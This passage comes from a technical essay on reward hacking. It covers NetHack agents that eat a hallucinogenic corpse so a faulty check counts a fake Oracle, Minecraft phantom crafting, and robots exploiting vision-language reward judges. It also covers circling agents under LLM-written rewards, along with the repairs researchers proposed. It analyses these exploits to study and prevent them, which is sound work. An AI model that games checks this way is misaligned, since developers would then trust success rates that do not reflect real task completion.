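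A developer who tested the bonus in these ways would have had good reason to trust it.

### How the agent passed the Oracle check

The Oracle task is much harder. The Oracle is around the fifth to ninth level, on one of two branches of the dungeon, and the environment gives a reward of 50 for reaching it and nothing for getting close. Before Motif, no method had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations.

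D'Oro, one of the paper's two lead authors, reports the results of three kinds of training in the post *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*. With the task reward alone, the agent never found the Oracle and learned nothing. With the bonus alone, it played in its usual careful way and never found the Oracle either. With both added together, it completed the task about 30% of the time.

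The team was curious about how the successful agents played, so they watched them, and found that the agents almost never went past the first level. The agent had learned the following routine:

1. It runs in circles on the first level and stays alive for thousands of steps, until a yellow mold appears. This is one particular kind of monster among hundreds.
2. It kills the mold and immediately eats the corpse, which contains a hallucinogen.
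3. While the hallucination lasts, the game displays monsters as random monsters and characters from other parts of the game.
4. The agent waits until another monster is next to it and does not attack, although it normally would.
5. At some point the game displays that monster as the Oracle. The environment pays 50 and counts the task as complete.

The last step works because, as D'Oro explains, the success check looks for the Oracle's symbol in a cell near the agent's own symbol on the game's map. The hallucination changes the symbols on that map, so the check cannot distinguish a real Oracle from a hallucinated one. D'Oro calls this behaviour wireheading, meaning that an agent tampers with the signal its reward depends on instead of changing the world as its designers wanted.

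A reader who knew NetHack well doubted that this could succeed so often. The game has about 385 types of monster, so a hallucinating agent has only a small chance of seeing the Oracle on any given turn. The reader estimated that the agent would need to spend about 137 turns next to a monster for a 30% chance, which a beginner's character would be unlikely to survive. The hallucination also lasts only about 200 turns.

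One of the lead authors re-examined the behaviour and replied in the comments. Pressing "Enter" changes the hallucinated images without any time passing in the game, so the agent can press it repeatedly next to a monster without being attacked. The hallucination presumably doesn't wear off during this either. This makes the routine much safer than it appears in the paper, where the agent might not survive the encounter. Once the agent is hallucinating next to a monster, it mostly just has to keep pressing "Enter" until it succeeds, so the 30% probably reflects how often it meets a yellow mold and lives long enough to use it.

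The benchmark penalizes wasting time this way. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020) describes a penalty of 0.001 for every action that does not advance the game's clock, such as walking into a wall or moving through menus. If all 385 types are equally likely, the agent needs 385 presses on average to see the Oracle, and the penalties add up to 0.39, compared with a reward of 50.

Some retellings give a higher success rate. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning, puts it at 40%. The original paper and D'Oro's post both put it at about 30%, and the abstract of Klissarov and colleagues' ICLR 2024 version gives no figure for this task. The source of the 40% is unclear, so 30% is the safer number to use.

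### What the bonus contributed

The agent went from never earning the task reward to earning it in nearly a third of episodes, so it was exploiting the task reward rather than the bonus. The 50 points for the Oracle were a false positive.

In the final step of the routine, the agent even passes up bonus reward. Messages about killing monsters are among the highest scoring, so an agent maximizing the bonus would attack the monster beside it. This agent does not attack because the task reward is worth far more. In the sparse tasks, the task reward had a weight of 10 and the bonus a weight of 0.1. Completing the Oracle task therefore adds 500 to the weighted sum, while a message that scores two standard deviations above the mean adds 0.2 the first time it appears. The agent would need 2,500 different messages with that score to equal the reward for completing the task once.

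The bonus made it possible for the agent to discover the routine. An agent that learns only from the Oracle reward gets no signal, so it never learns to survive for thousands of turns. Motif's agent learned from the bonus to survive that long and to fight, and it may have learned to eat corpses the same way. The highest-scoring messages include two in which the game asks whether to eat a corpse, one of a sewer rat and one of a rothe. Klissarov and colleagues don't draw this connection, but it would explain why the agent ate enough corpses to come across a hallucinogenic one.

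After that, the agent could probably have discovered the exploit by luck. If an episode lasts 5,000 steps, a training run of 2 billion steps contains 400,000 episodes. An accident that happens once in 50,000 episodes would happen about eight times, and a reward of 500 each time would push PPO strongly toward making it more likely.

Another reader asked whether the language model had come up with the idea of hallucinating. A commenter who had talked to the author said it had not, and the design of Motif supports that answer. Llama compared pairs of messages before the agent started training, and every task with the default prompt used the same comparisons. Llama gave the agent no instructions and had no part in the success check.

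A theoretically safe bonus would not have prevented the exploit. Potential-based shaping guarantees that the best policy under the task reward stays the best, but here the agent earns the task reward by hallucinating, so the guarantee would have protected the exploit. Methods that put the task reward first and limit how much of it the agent may give up for the bonus would not have helped either, since the hallucinating agent gives up none.

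### A reworded prompt and a corrected check

Klissarov and colleagues made two changes that each eliminated the hallucination routine. First, they reworded Llama's prompt. They kept the request almost the same, but called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", asked the model to comment on its uncertainty, and asked which message was more likely to show improvement with respect to the goal. They then trained a new reward model on Llama's new answers and a new agent on the resulting bonus. This agent went down the dungeon to look for the real Oracle.

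The success check was the same in both cases, and it would have accepted a hallucinated Oracle from the second agent too. The difference must come from the bonus or from chance. A bonus that favours descending slightly more could lead the agent to the real Oracle before it hallucinates one. The first successful route then earns 500, and training makes the agent follow it more often. If this is what happened, small early differences in the scores could decide which strategy the agent learns.

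The experiment compares only two wordings, so it doesn't show which part of the new prompt mattered. The main results are averages over ten random seeds, but Klissarov and colleagues do not say how many seeds they used for this comparison. On the score task, the same change of wording made no significant difference. They suggest that wording matters less when many kinds of behaviour count as success. Checking a prompt on an easy task can therefore miss a problem that appears on a harder one.

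Agents completed the Oracle task much more consistently with Llama 2 70B than with the 7-billion or 13-billion version. Most of this advantage must have come from the exploit, because the 70B agent with the default prompt almost never left the first level. A graph of success against model size would therefore overstate how much agents improved at the task, since they mainly got better at passing a faulty check.

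The second change was to the check. In a version the team named oracle-sober, the agent must be next to the Oracle and not hallucinating. With both rewards, Motif's agent still completed this version, though less often than the original. With the bonus alone, it did slightly better than the other methods. The agent could therefore learn the intended route, but an easier one was enough to pass the original check.

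Klissarov and colleagues think a prompt mentioning the task could raise the success rate further, since the Oracle is on only one of the dungeon's two branches. The correction addresses only hallucination. The team could write it because they had watched the agent and knew what to exclude.

Later projects have treated the Oracle task with some caution. Zheng and colleagues kept the original version "for completeness" and mentioned the earlier reward hacking. *MaestroMotif* (2024), which builds on Motif, replaced it with reaching Delphi, where the Oracle lives, on the grounds that a player must pass Delphi to finish the game but never needs to deal with the Oracle. The change may also make the task harder to fake, since hallucination changes how monsters look but not where the agent is.

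### Misalignment by composition

Klissarov and colleagues use "misalignment by composition" to describe two rewards that each lead to aligned behaviour when an agent optimises them separately, but lead to behaviour nobody wanted when an agent optimises their sum. D'Oro adds that two harmless rewards can become harmful in combination if one of them makes the agent more capable. He suspects that chat models could have the same problem, because developers often train them on several rewards at once, though the NetHack experiments don't test this.

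A simpler explanation is that the success check was faulty from the start, and Motif's agent was the first that could exploit it. Meta AI's benchmark announcement, *NetHack Learning Environment to advance deep reinforcement learning*, calls all of the benchmark's tasks "only proxy tasks". The Oracle reward and the intended goal were hackable, in the formal sense of the first section, before anyone added a bonus. An agent that sometimes finds the real Oracle could earn more reward by hallucinating often instead, but it would do worse at what the designers wanted.

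Five of Motif's training set-ups help to separate the two explanations:

| Task reward | Bonus | Success check | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | None | Original | Nothing useful |
| No | Default prompt | Original | Careful play, but no Oracle |
| Yes | Default prompt | Original | To hallucinate the Oracle |
| Yes | Reworded prompt | Original | To go down and look for the Oracle |
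| Yes | Default prompt | Hallucinations don't count | To reach the real Oracle, with less frequent success |

The first row is weak evidence for the idea of composition. It is supposed to show that the task reward alone leads to aligned behaviour, but the agent in that row never received the reward, so it never learned to optimise it. D'Oro describes this agent as incompetent, and its failure to cheat doesn't show what a competent agent would do with the same reward. A competent agent would probably find that hallucinating earns the reward.

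Other NetHack agents have exploited a task reward without a language model. The agent that killed its pet in 99.4% of games was training on the score alone. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in the 2021 NetHack Challenge stayed on the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly, which earned points but brought them no closer to the amulet. In both cases, a single flawed reward came often enough for agents to learn from it. The Oracle reward was also flawed, but it was so sparse that the flaw went unnoticed for three years.

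The simpler explanation fits the fourth row less well. That agent had the same faulty check, and its bonus made it capable enough to reach the real Oracle, but it didn't cheat. So a flawed task reward and a capable agent are not enough to predict an exploit. Whether an agent exploits the flaw also depends on which behaviours the bonus makes likely along the way, and Klissarov and colleagues could not have worked this out from either reward alone.

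On balance, the flaw in the check is the cause, and "misalignment by composition" is a good name for why testing would miss it. A developer who tested each reward separately would see an agent that does nothing interesting with the task reward and plays carefully, rather like a human, with the bonus. Neither test would reveal the hallucination routine, and the combined agent's success rate would look like a breakthrough.

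A more direct experiment would train an agent on the bonus alone until it plays well, then remove the bonus and continue training with the Oracle reward. If the agent still learned to hallucinate, it would not need both rewards at once, and skill from any source would be enough.

### Phantom crafting in Minecraft

OpenAI did something fairly close to that experiment when it trained an agent to play Minecraft, an open-world game in which players gather materials and turn them into tools, each of which gives access to better materials. According to Dharna and colleagues, the agent learned first from people and then from rewards, with no bonus from a language model.

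Video PreTraining (VPT) starts with a small set of recordings in which the players' key presses and mouse movements are known. A network learns from these to infer which action a player took between one video frame and the next. The researchers used this network to label a huge collection of Minecraft videos from the internet, then trained a model to imitate the players in them. This gave the model a broad knowledge of how people play, and the researchers trained it further with reinforcement learning on goals such as obtaining a diamond.

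The agent received a reward for obtaining certain items. If a player clicks on an item in the game's recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory without being crafted. The item is useless and uses up no materials, and the game does not record a crafting event, but the reward function still counted it as obtained. The agent learned this trick and collected the reward for a crafting table without having one.

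A player needs a real crafting table to make a wooden pickaxe, and needs the pickaxe to get better materials, so the agent with the phantom table got stuck near the beginning. The researchers suspected this was the main reason training from the general model failed to produce even the early tools.

In both exploits, the reward depended on what the game displayed, a symbol on the map or an item in the inventory, and the agent found a way to change the display without doing what it stood for. Both agents were also much more skilled than one that starts from scratch. Motif's agent got its skill from a second reward and the Minecraft agent from imitation, so this kind of exploit doesn't require combining two rewards. This supports the simpler explanation of the Oracle case, although the comparison is loose because the games and reward functions differ in many ways.

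Phantom crafting, the Minecraft exploit, also disappeared when the researchers left the reward unchanged but started the agents from a different version of the model. This version had trained further on the first few minutes of human games, in which players nearly always craft a table and simple tools. The researchers guess that these agents already had a strong habit of crafting properly. The reworded prompt in NetHack may have worked similarly, by making the agent try the intended route first.

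In Minecraft, however, phantom crafting earns one quick reward but blocks all the later ones, so it lowers the total for an agent that can already make better tools. Dharna and colleagues suggest that such an agent would give up the trick if it came across it again. In the Oracle task, a hallucinated Oracle earns the same 50 points as a real one and ends the task, so there are no later rewards to lose. An agent that can reach the real Oracle would still gain by switching to hallucinating if that is quicker or safer.

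## Similarity rewards in Montezuma's Revenge, MiniGrid and Crafter

The NetHack agent exploited the task's success check, while its bonus worked more or less as intended. When the bonus comes from a vision-language model, which compares images with text, the bonus itself can be flawed. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, tested such bonuses in three games and found that agents mostly did worse with them than without them. The bonuses rewarded many things unrelated to the instructions, even falling off a cliff. It is less clear whether the agents learned to seek out these false positive rewards or were only slowed down by them. The best evidence of exploitation comes from a simulated reward that involved no vision-language model.

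### Goals suggested by a language model

One of the bonuses they tested is based on ELLM (Exploring with LLMs). Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) presented ELLM in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* and tested it in a household simulator and in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which players unlock achievements such as placing a crafting table.

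ELLM compares text with text. At each step, a program describes what the agent sees and carries, and a language model suggests goals that make sense in that situation, such as chopping a tree. A second program writes a caption for what the agent has just done. An encoder E turns the caption c and each suggested goal g into embeddings. For the goal that matches best, the bonus is

bonus = cos(E(c), E(g)) if this exceeds a threshold T, and 0 otherwise

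where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. ELLM also drops any goal that the agent has already reached in the episode, so each goal pays only once. Du and colleagues found this filter essential.

Agents trained on this bonus alone unlocked about six achievements per episode. Agents with novelty bonuses unlocked fewer than three, and an agent whose bonus came from an exact list of sensible goals unlocked about nine. The tests used a modified version of Crafter in which agents did more damage to enemies and needed less wood. Agents also chose from 260 actions, many of them nonsensical, so common sense could help more.

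False positives were common. About 32% of the goals that earned a bonus, such as attacking a plant, went against common sense. In another test, a trained network wrote the captions from the screen. It missed an average of 11% of true achievements and often triggered bonuses for achievements that the agent had not unlocked, especially when their names shared a word such as "wood" or "stone". Agents learned less with these captions but still did fairly well, and Du and colleagues report no exploit. The once-per-episode filter probably helped.

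### Scoring the screen against a walkthrough

Huang and colleagues used a harder set-up, in which the model has to judge what is on the screen. They tested it in Crafter, MiniGrid and Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari platform game. In the game's first room, the player has to climb down ladders, cross on a rope and jump over a skull to get a key, then go back and open a door with it. The MiniGrid task gives a reward of 1 only after the agent has touched several objects in the right order across nine rooms.

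The researchers wrote a walkthrough for each game, which is a list of instructions such as "jump over the skull". The one for Montezuma's Revenge had 97. A pointer marks the current instruction l, and at each step the agent can receive

bonus = cos(E(τ), E(l))

where τ is its recent behaviour on the screen. Both embeddings come from CLIP, which learned from images and their captions. One version of the bonus, Pixl2R, embeds only the latest frame. The other, ELLM-, embeds a series of frames and uses the written walkthrough in place of a language model's suggestions.

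The bonus for an instruction adds up until it reaches 2.0, and then the pointer moves to the next instruction. This is much looser than ELLM's filter because the agent can earn a bonus repeatedly for the same behaviour, and the pointer moves on even if the agent has not carried out the instruction. For example, if standing near the skull gives a similarity of 0.5, an agent can collect the full 2.0 in four steps without jumping over anything.

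Game graphics look very different from photographs, so the team trained CLIP further on recordings of expert play. They had about 80,000 pairs of recordings and instructions for Crafter and MiniGrid, but only about 300 for Montezuma's Revenge. They also included deliberately mismatched pairs to teach the model to distinguish them from correct ones.

### Reversed, negated, reordered and truncated pairs

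In the first test, which did not involve an agent, Huang and colleagues took recordings paired with matching instructions and altered either the recording or the instruction so that the two no longer matched. The examples in this table are illustrations.

| Change | Recording | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | Climbing down the ladder, played backwards | Climb down the ladder |
| Negation | Climbing down the ladder | Do not climb down the ladder |
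| Reordering | Opening the door, then getting the key | Get the key, then open the door |
| Truncation | Getting the key | Get the key, then open the door |

In all three games, the altered pairs still received high similarity scores. Huang and colleagues distinguish two faults. "State entanglement" means the score depends more on shared words than on what happens in the world, so "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" are scored as similar. "Composition insensitivity" means the score hardly changes when steps are reordered or left out.

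Truncation is probably the most important of the four for training, because an agent can easily do only the first half of an instruction, whereas it can't negate one. A bonus for doing that half gives the agent little incentive to finish.

The same models did much better on ordinary test pairs. Huang and colleagues report a precision of 0.98 for both bonuses in Crafter, so only 2% of accepted pairs were wrong. They conclude that a bonus can look accurate on test data and still mislead an agent in unfamiliar situations. That is plausible, but the 0.98 may be too high for Pixl2R, for which they also list a recall of 0.98 and an F1 score of 0.76. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so if both were 0.98, F1 would be 0.98 too. If the recall and F1 score are right, the precision is only about 0.62.

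### Bonuses for falling off cliffs

The team next mapped where agents received the bonus during training. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents received it across large parts of the room, including when they fell off cliffs. MiniGrid and Crafter have no fixed camera view, so the researchers measured how long before or after the goal state each bonus came. Many came too early, which makes them false positives. In MiniGrid, the model also often failed to detect that the agent had reached the goal, probably because the game's abstract shapes are unlike anything in CLIP's original training data.

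To compare agents, Huang and colleagues combined their success rates s₁, …, s_N on the N instructions into one score:

score = exp( (1/N) Σₖ ln(1 + sₖ) ) − 1

For the same average success rate, the formula gives a higher score to an agent that succeeds evenly across instructions. With rates in percent, an agent that always completes one of two instructions and never the other scores about 9, while an agent that completes each half the time scores 50. All the agents below trained with PPO. DEIR is a novelty bonus that doesn't use a language model.

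| Bonus | Montezuma's Revenge | MiniGrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Pixl2R and DEIR | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| ELLM- and DEIR | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

The MiniGrid results are the strongest evidence of harm. Adding Pixl2R halved the score of plain PPO and cut DEIR's score from 55.5 to 17.3. The result for ELLM- alone is less certain, since its score varied by about 10 points either way.

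In Crafter, the walkthrough itself may have lowered the score. It gave a fixed series of steps to a diamond and didn't cover what to do when a zombie attacks, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it hindered the agents. The score might have dropped even if the reward model had detected perfectly when the agents followed the instructions.

The Montezuma scores are too low to support much of a conclusion. If they cover all 97 instructions, an agent would score 0.15 by always completing three of them and never the other 94.

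None of these results shows that agents exploited the bonus. The maps show that falling earned rewards, but an unskilled agent falls often anyway. Exploitation would mean that agents fell more often as they trained because the bonus rewarded it. Huang and colleagues do describe agents in Montezuma's Revenge that settled for easy ways to earn the bonus, such as moving in one direction, and avoided harder actions that needed good timing. That sounds like exploitation, but they don't say how often it happened.

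### False positives against false negatives

A false negative is the opposite error, a missing reward for something the agent did correctly. CLIP makes both kinds of error, so Huang and colleagues simulated bonuses from the games' internal data to study them separately. In one comparison, they started with a perfect bonus for reaching each subgoal, then either removed the bonus from x% of the rewarded states or added one-off bonuses of 0.1 at locations covering x% of the map. Adding bonuses lowered the final score more than removing them.

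This supports their view that false positives do more damage, but the two errors aren't the same size. In a game with 10 subgoals and 1,000 locations, a 10% false negative rate would remove one correct bonus, while a 10% false positive rate would add 100 false ones, worth 10 in total. False positives might do more harm only because there are more of them.

Another simulation, in the paper's appendix, is more informative because it shows what the agents did. They had to pass through three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge and leave by a particular door. The novelty bonus here was random network distillation (RND). The last column measures reward over all of training, so agents that learn sooner score higher.

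| Bonus | Success rate | Area under the reward curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | All runs failed |
| Perfect instruction bonus | 100% | 0.287 |
| RND | 100% | 0.550 |
| RND and perfect instruction bonus | 100% | 0.608 |
| RND and instruction bonus with near misses | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| RND and instruction bonus in any order | 16.7% | 0.051 |

The near-miss bonus also gave a small reward when the agent was close to a target, so an agent falling past a platform could collect some of it. Agents trained with this bonus visited dead ends more often than those trained with the perfect bonus, but maps of the two groups' movements look much the same, and the difference could be noise.

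The any-order bonus rewarded the agent for following later instructions even if it had skipped the earlier ones. The last instruction was to walk left to the door, and the map shows that the agent kept going there, although it couldn't open the door without the key. This is bonus exploitation, because the agent settled on behaviour that earned the bonus but not the task reward. Carrying out every instruction would still have earned the largest total, so the failure came from how the agent learned, and a guarantee about the optimal policy would not have ruled it out.

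This does not prove that CLIP's bonus had the same effect. In the experiments with CLIP, the pointer moves through the instructions one at a time, so an agent can't skip to the last one. The agent can still skip parts of a single instruction or advance the pointer with false positives.

Even a correct bonus can keep agents from finding a shorter route. In the same table, agents with RND alone learned faster than agents with the perfect instruction bonus alone, because they discovered that they could jump straight to the rope. The instruction bonus kept agents on the walkthrough's longer route by a ladder and a conveyor belt.

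### The argument from optimistic estimates

Huang and colleagues also argue from theory that false positives should be worse. They treat the bonus as an estimate h(s) of V\*(s), the best return an agent can get from state s. In a task that pays 1 at the goal, with γ = 0.99, V\* is 0.37 for an agent 100 steps away. If a false positive implies that the agent already has the key and needs only 20 more steps, the estimate rises to 0.82.

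Their argument uses a 2021 theorem by Ching-An Cheng and colleagues about agents that learn with such estimates. The theorem divides the gap between the best policy and the agent's policy into two parts. One part depends on how well the algorithm learns, and the other, the bias, depends on h:

bias ≤ (1 − λ)γ · (U + O)

U = E[ Σₜ (λγ)ᵗ⁻¹ (V\*(sₜ) − h(sₜ)) ], along the path of the best policy

O = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ (h(sₜ) − Ṽ(sₜ)) ], along the path of the agent's policy

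Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, and lower values make the agent rely more on h. Ṽ is the best return from a state once h is part of the reward. U measures underestimates and O measures overestimates.

In the theorem, h is pessimistic if no state's estimate is higher than what the agent can expect from its best next step, counting both the reward and the next state's estimate. Then O can't be positive, so U alone limits the bias. A single overestimate can break this condition. O also depends on where the agent goes, and an agent that follows the bonus may visit more and more overestimated states. This feedback is the most convincing part of the argument, because experience corrects an agent's own overestimates, but a false bonus reinforces them each time the agent receives it.

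The argument has several gaps:

- It assumes that completing an instruction always corresponds to reaching certain states. Huang and colleagues admit that this may be too strong for ELLM-, which judges a series of frames.
- Their formula for h multiplies V\* by a number between 0 and 1, so taken literally it could never overestimate anything. The argument works only if V\* in that formula is itself a guess based on the instructions the agent seems to have completed.
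- The theorem gives an upper limit on the bias, and a higher limit doesn't have to mean slower learning.
- False negatives make U larger. An estimate of 0 everywhere is pessimistic too, and it is no help at all.

The theorem therefore gives a reason to worry about overestimates, but it doesn't prove that a false positive is more harmful than a false negative of the same size.

### Paying once, and paying less for common signals

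The repair that Huang and colleagues propose is BiMI, short for binary mutual information. It replaces the similarity score with

bonus = max( 1[p(l|τ) ≥ q] − p(l), 0 )

where p(l|τ) is the model's score for how well behaviour τ fulfils instruction l. The term in square brackets is 1 if the score reaches a threshold q and 0 otherwise. The researchers choose q from correct pairs, aiming to accept at least 90% of them. The last term, p(l), is the fraction of steps on which the agent's previous policy passed the threshold. Once an instruction pays, the pointer moves on, so it can't pay again.

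The bonus for climbing a ladder is 0.95 if the model detects climbing on 5% of steps, but falls to 0.40 if it detects climbing on 60% of steps, since it is then probably responding to something else. This also discourages exploitation, because an agent that learns to trigger a signal constantly reduces its bonus in the next round of training.

| Bonus | Montezuma's Revenge | MiniGrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
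| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R, one-time payment only | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| Pixl2R, full BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Pixl2R, full BiMI and DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| ELLM-, one-time payment only | 0.151 | 29.7 | 11.1 |
| ELLM-, full BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| ELLM-, full BiMI and DEIR | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

Huang and colleagues report that BiMI improved Pixl2R by 67% and ELLM- by 22%, averaged over three games. Nearly all of the improvement comes from MiniGrid, where BiMI lifted both methods above plain PPO, which scored 24.9, but neither reached DEIR's 55.5 without being combined with DEIR. In Montezuma's Revenge, BiMI helped most in combination with DEIR. Agents with both bonuses scored about 0.27, compared with 0.174 for DEIR alone, and received very little reward for falling off cliffs.

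In Crafter, the one-time payment helped slightly, but subtracting the frequency hurt performance. Agents have to drink water repeatedly to survive, and BiMI treats frequent signals as suspicious. Every version with a similarity bonus still scored below plain PPO's 16.8.

BiMI also makes the bonus smaller. An instruction that could add 2.0 to the reward now adds at most 1, so any flaw in the bonus matters less. Some of the gain may come from the smaller size alone, and comparing BiMI with the original bonus at a lower weight would show how much.

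### Newer models as judges of robot videos

Robotics researchers have begun to use vision-language models much newer than CLIP to judge from video whether a robot's attempt succeeded. This judgement usually replaces the task reward during training, and the researchers measure true success separately.

These models still make serious mistakes. In one example from *RoboReward* (2026), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics, gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the robot was still holding a toy monkey above a towel. It gave 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer as instructed.

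Agents can learn to exploit such errors. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm on an assembly task, using only a vision-language model's yes-or-no judgement as the reward. The reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The model often labelled the task complete too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the part.

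Their repair rewrites the instruction before training. A second model proposes new wordings, and the researchers test each one on a few human demonstrations with

objective = true negative rate + 0.01 × true positive rate

This scoring rewards avoiding false positives above almost everything else, in line with Huang and colleagues' conclusion. A prompt that makes the model recognise every success but wrongly accept 2% of failures scores 0.99. A prompt that makes it always answer "no" scores 1.00, just short of the perfect 1.01. Once the search has found such a prompt, it rarely finds a better one, so Gumbsch and colleagues run it several times from different starting points.

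*SOLE-R1* (2026) helps to separate reward hacking from a weak signal by comparing the success a reward model perceives with the robot's true success. If perceived success is high but the robot is failing, it has hacked the reward, and if both are low, the reward has given it too little to learn from. With GPT-5 and Gemini as judges, most failures were due to hacking. With SOLE-R1, a purpose-built reward model, more were due to a weak signal. Comparing the bonus that Huang and colleagues' agents collected with the instructions they completed would settle much of the doubt about those agents.

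Another option is to accept only confident judgements. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a video model to generate extra robot attempts, then trained the robot to imitate the successful ones. Video models tend to show attempts succeeding more often than they would in reality, so they trained theirs further on real attempts, including failures. They also trained a vision-language model to answer whether each attempt succeeded, and kept an attempt only if the probability of "yes" exceeded a threshold. Success rates rose by 39.2 percentage points over the original robot policy, with 11.6 of those points coming from the generated attempts.

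A threshold helps only if false successes get lower scores than real ones, and sometimes they don't. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from a vision-language model named Robometer. On a set of attempts, Robometer's standard success test accepted 89% of those that opened the wrong drawer but only 73% of the true successes. As with the confusion between the red pill and the blue pill, the model detects that a drawer is opening but not whether it is the one in the instruction.

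After training with Robometer, the robot's success rate at opening the right drawer rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but its rate of failing by opening the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. With the simulator's own success signal as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed. A real robot showed the same pattern. A developer who looked only at the success rate would have thought that training with Robometer was going well.

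Luo and colleagues explain this with a simple model of training. If a penalty keeps the new policy close to the old one, training multiplies the frequency of each attempt by about e^(k × score), where k is the strength of optimisation, and then rescales the frequencies to add up to 1. Before training, successes scored 0.64 on average and wrong-drawer failures 0.61. The overall mean was 0.32, so other failures, in which the robot mostly made little progress, must have averaged about 0.18. If every attempt had the average score for its type, then at k = 2 successes would rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. Wrong-drawer failures can increase even though they score slightly below successes, because both replace the lower-scoring failures.

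Developers can therefore run a check before training. They let the untrained policy attempt the task a few hundred times and see whether wrong-object attempts score higher than the attempts they could replace. The check correctly predicted the outcome in all nine of the team's studies, and the researchers made seven of those predictions before training. In one block-stacking task that the check had flagged, training raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong block from 20% to 69%.

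The team also repaired the reward without labelling any attempts. After each attempt, they put every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place in the simulator, rendered the images again and had Robometer score them, so a robot that had opened the wrong drawer appeared to have done nothing. With this reward, success at the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as with the simulator's own success signal.

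## Reward code written by a language model in MiniGrid

When a language model writes a reward as a program, a person can inspect it more easily than a similarity score and can often work out what an agent would gain by exploiting it. In the clearest case, Wang and colleagues had a language model write bonus functions for MiniGrid. One function gave the agent 0.02 for every forward step, and a short calculation shows that walking forever could be worth twice as much as reaching the goal. Other generated functions greatly raised success, though it is less clear how much of the improvement came from correcting flaws in the functions.

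### Eureka's search for a reward program

Much of this work builds on *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulated robot task, without its reward, and a description of what the robot should do. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions in Python. Eureka trained an agent on each one with PPO and scored the agent with a fitness function, the benchmark's own measure of performance. It then sent GPT-4 the best reward function, its fitness, and the value of each reward term at several points in training, and GPT-4 wrote 16 revised versions. Each search had five rounds, and each task had five searches, for a total of 400 reward functions per task.

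GPT-4 needs the value of each term in the reward function because a low fitness score alone isn't enough to identify why the function failed. For example, a term that hardly changes during training may give the agent nothing to learn from.

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with ten kinds of robot. They report that its rewards outperformed expert-written ones on 83% of tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, because in the detailed results they describe Eureka as equal or better on all nine tasks in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in the other, which makes 24 of 29.

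Readable code can still contain mistakes that are easy to miss. One published example rewards a robot hand for turning an object to a target angle, and subtracts a penalty if the object spins too fast:

penalty = 0.2 × e^(−5 × (speed − 0.5)) if speed > 0.5, and 0 otherwise

The penalty falls from 0.2 just above the limit to 0.016 at a speed of 1 and 0.001 at a speed of 1.5, but a speed penalty should probably rise as the object spins faster.

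Eureka can tolerate some mistakes like this because it selects reward functions by fitness. If an agent collects the generated reward without doing the task, it gets a low fitness score and the search drops that reward function. This protects against exploitation of the generated reward, but not of the fitness function, which a person still has to supply. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) calls Eureka's inability to define good performance for itself a serious limitation.

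Later systems have changed how the search works. *RF-Agent* (2026), for instance, treats the language model as an agent that plans as it moves from one reward function to the next. Eureka's original loop is still used for comparison. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) runs a version of it with GPT-6 Astra and only four candidates, in two rounds of two.

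### Thirteen environments and five kinds of reward

Wang and colleagues used far fewer candidates than Eureka and paid more attention to why functions fail. They tested nine MiniGrid puzzles and four simulated robot tasks, and compared five conditions:

- the task reward alone
- a bonus function from a single request to the language model
- a function that the model revised up to three times, after trial runs of 500 episodes each in MiniGrid
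- a function written by hand
- random network distillation, the novelty bonus whose results on DoorKey the first section described

Each condition usually had ten seeds, and each seed had its own generated reward function. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote these functions in the main experiments.

At every step, the function receives the agent's view, its action, the task reward and some facts about the game, such as what the agent is carrying and whether a door has just opened. It returns the reward that PPO trains on. In the published examples, the function adds bonuses to the task reward. Eureka's functions instead replace the task reward during training, and Eureka uses the fitness function only to select which of them to keep.

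### Why walking in circles was worth more than the goal

On the 8×8 DoorKey grid, one generated reward function added a bonus of 0.02 for every forward step. The agent's total reward was high, but it reached the goal in only about 5% of episodes. Wang and colleagues report that it had learned to walk in circles to collect the bonus. They call this kind of mistake reward flooding, because frequent small rewards outweigh the reward for finishing. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes the same pattern in a boat-racing game, where an agent kept circling a small area to collect the same items and never finished the race.

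The incentive is easiest to calculate if every step pays a bonus b and reaching the goal pays R and ends the episode. Suppose the agent is n steps from the goal. The two options are worth

finishing: b(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿR

circling forever: b/(1 − γ)

and the difference, circling minus finishing, is

γⁿ × [ b/(1 − γ) − R ].

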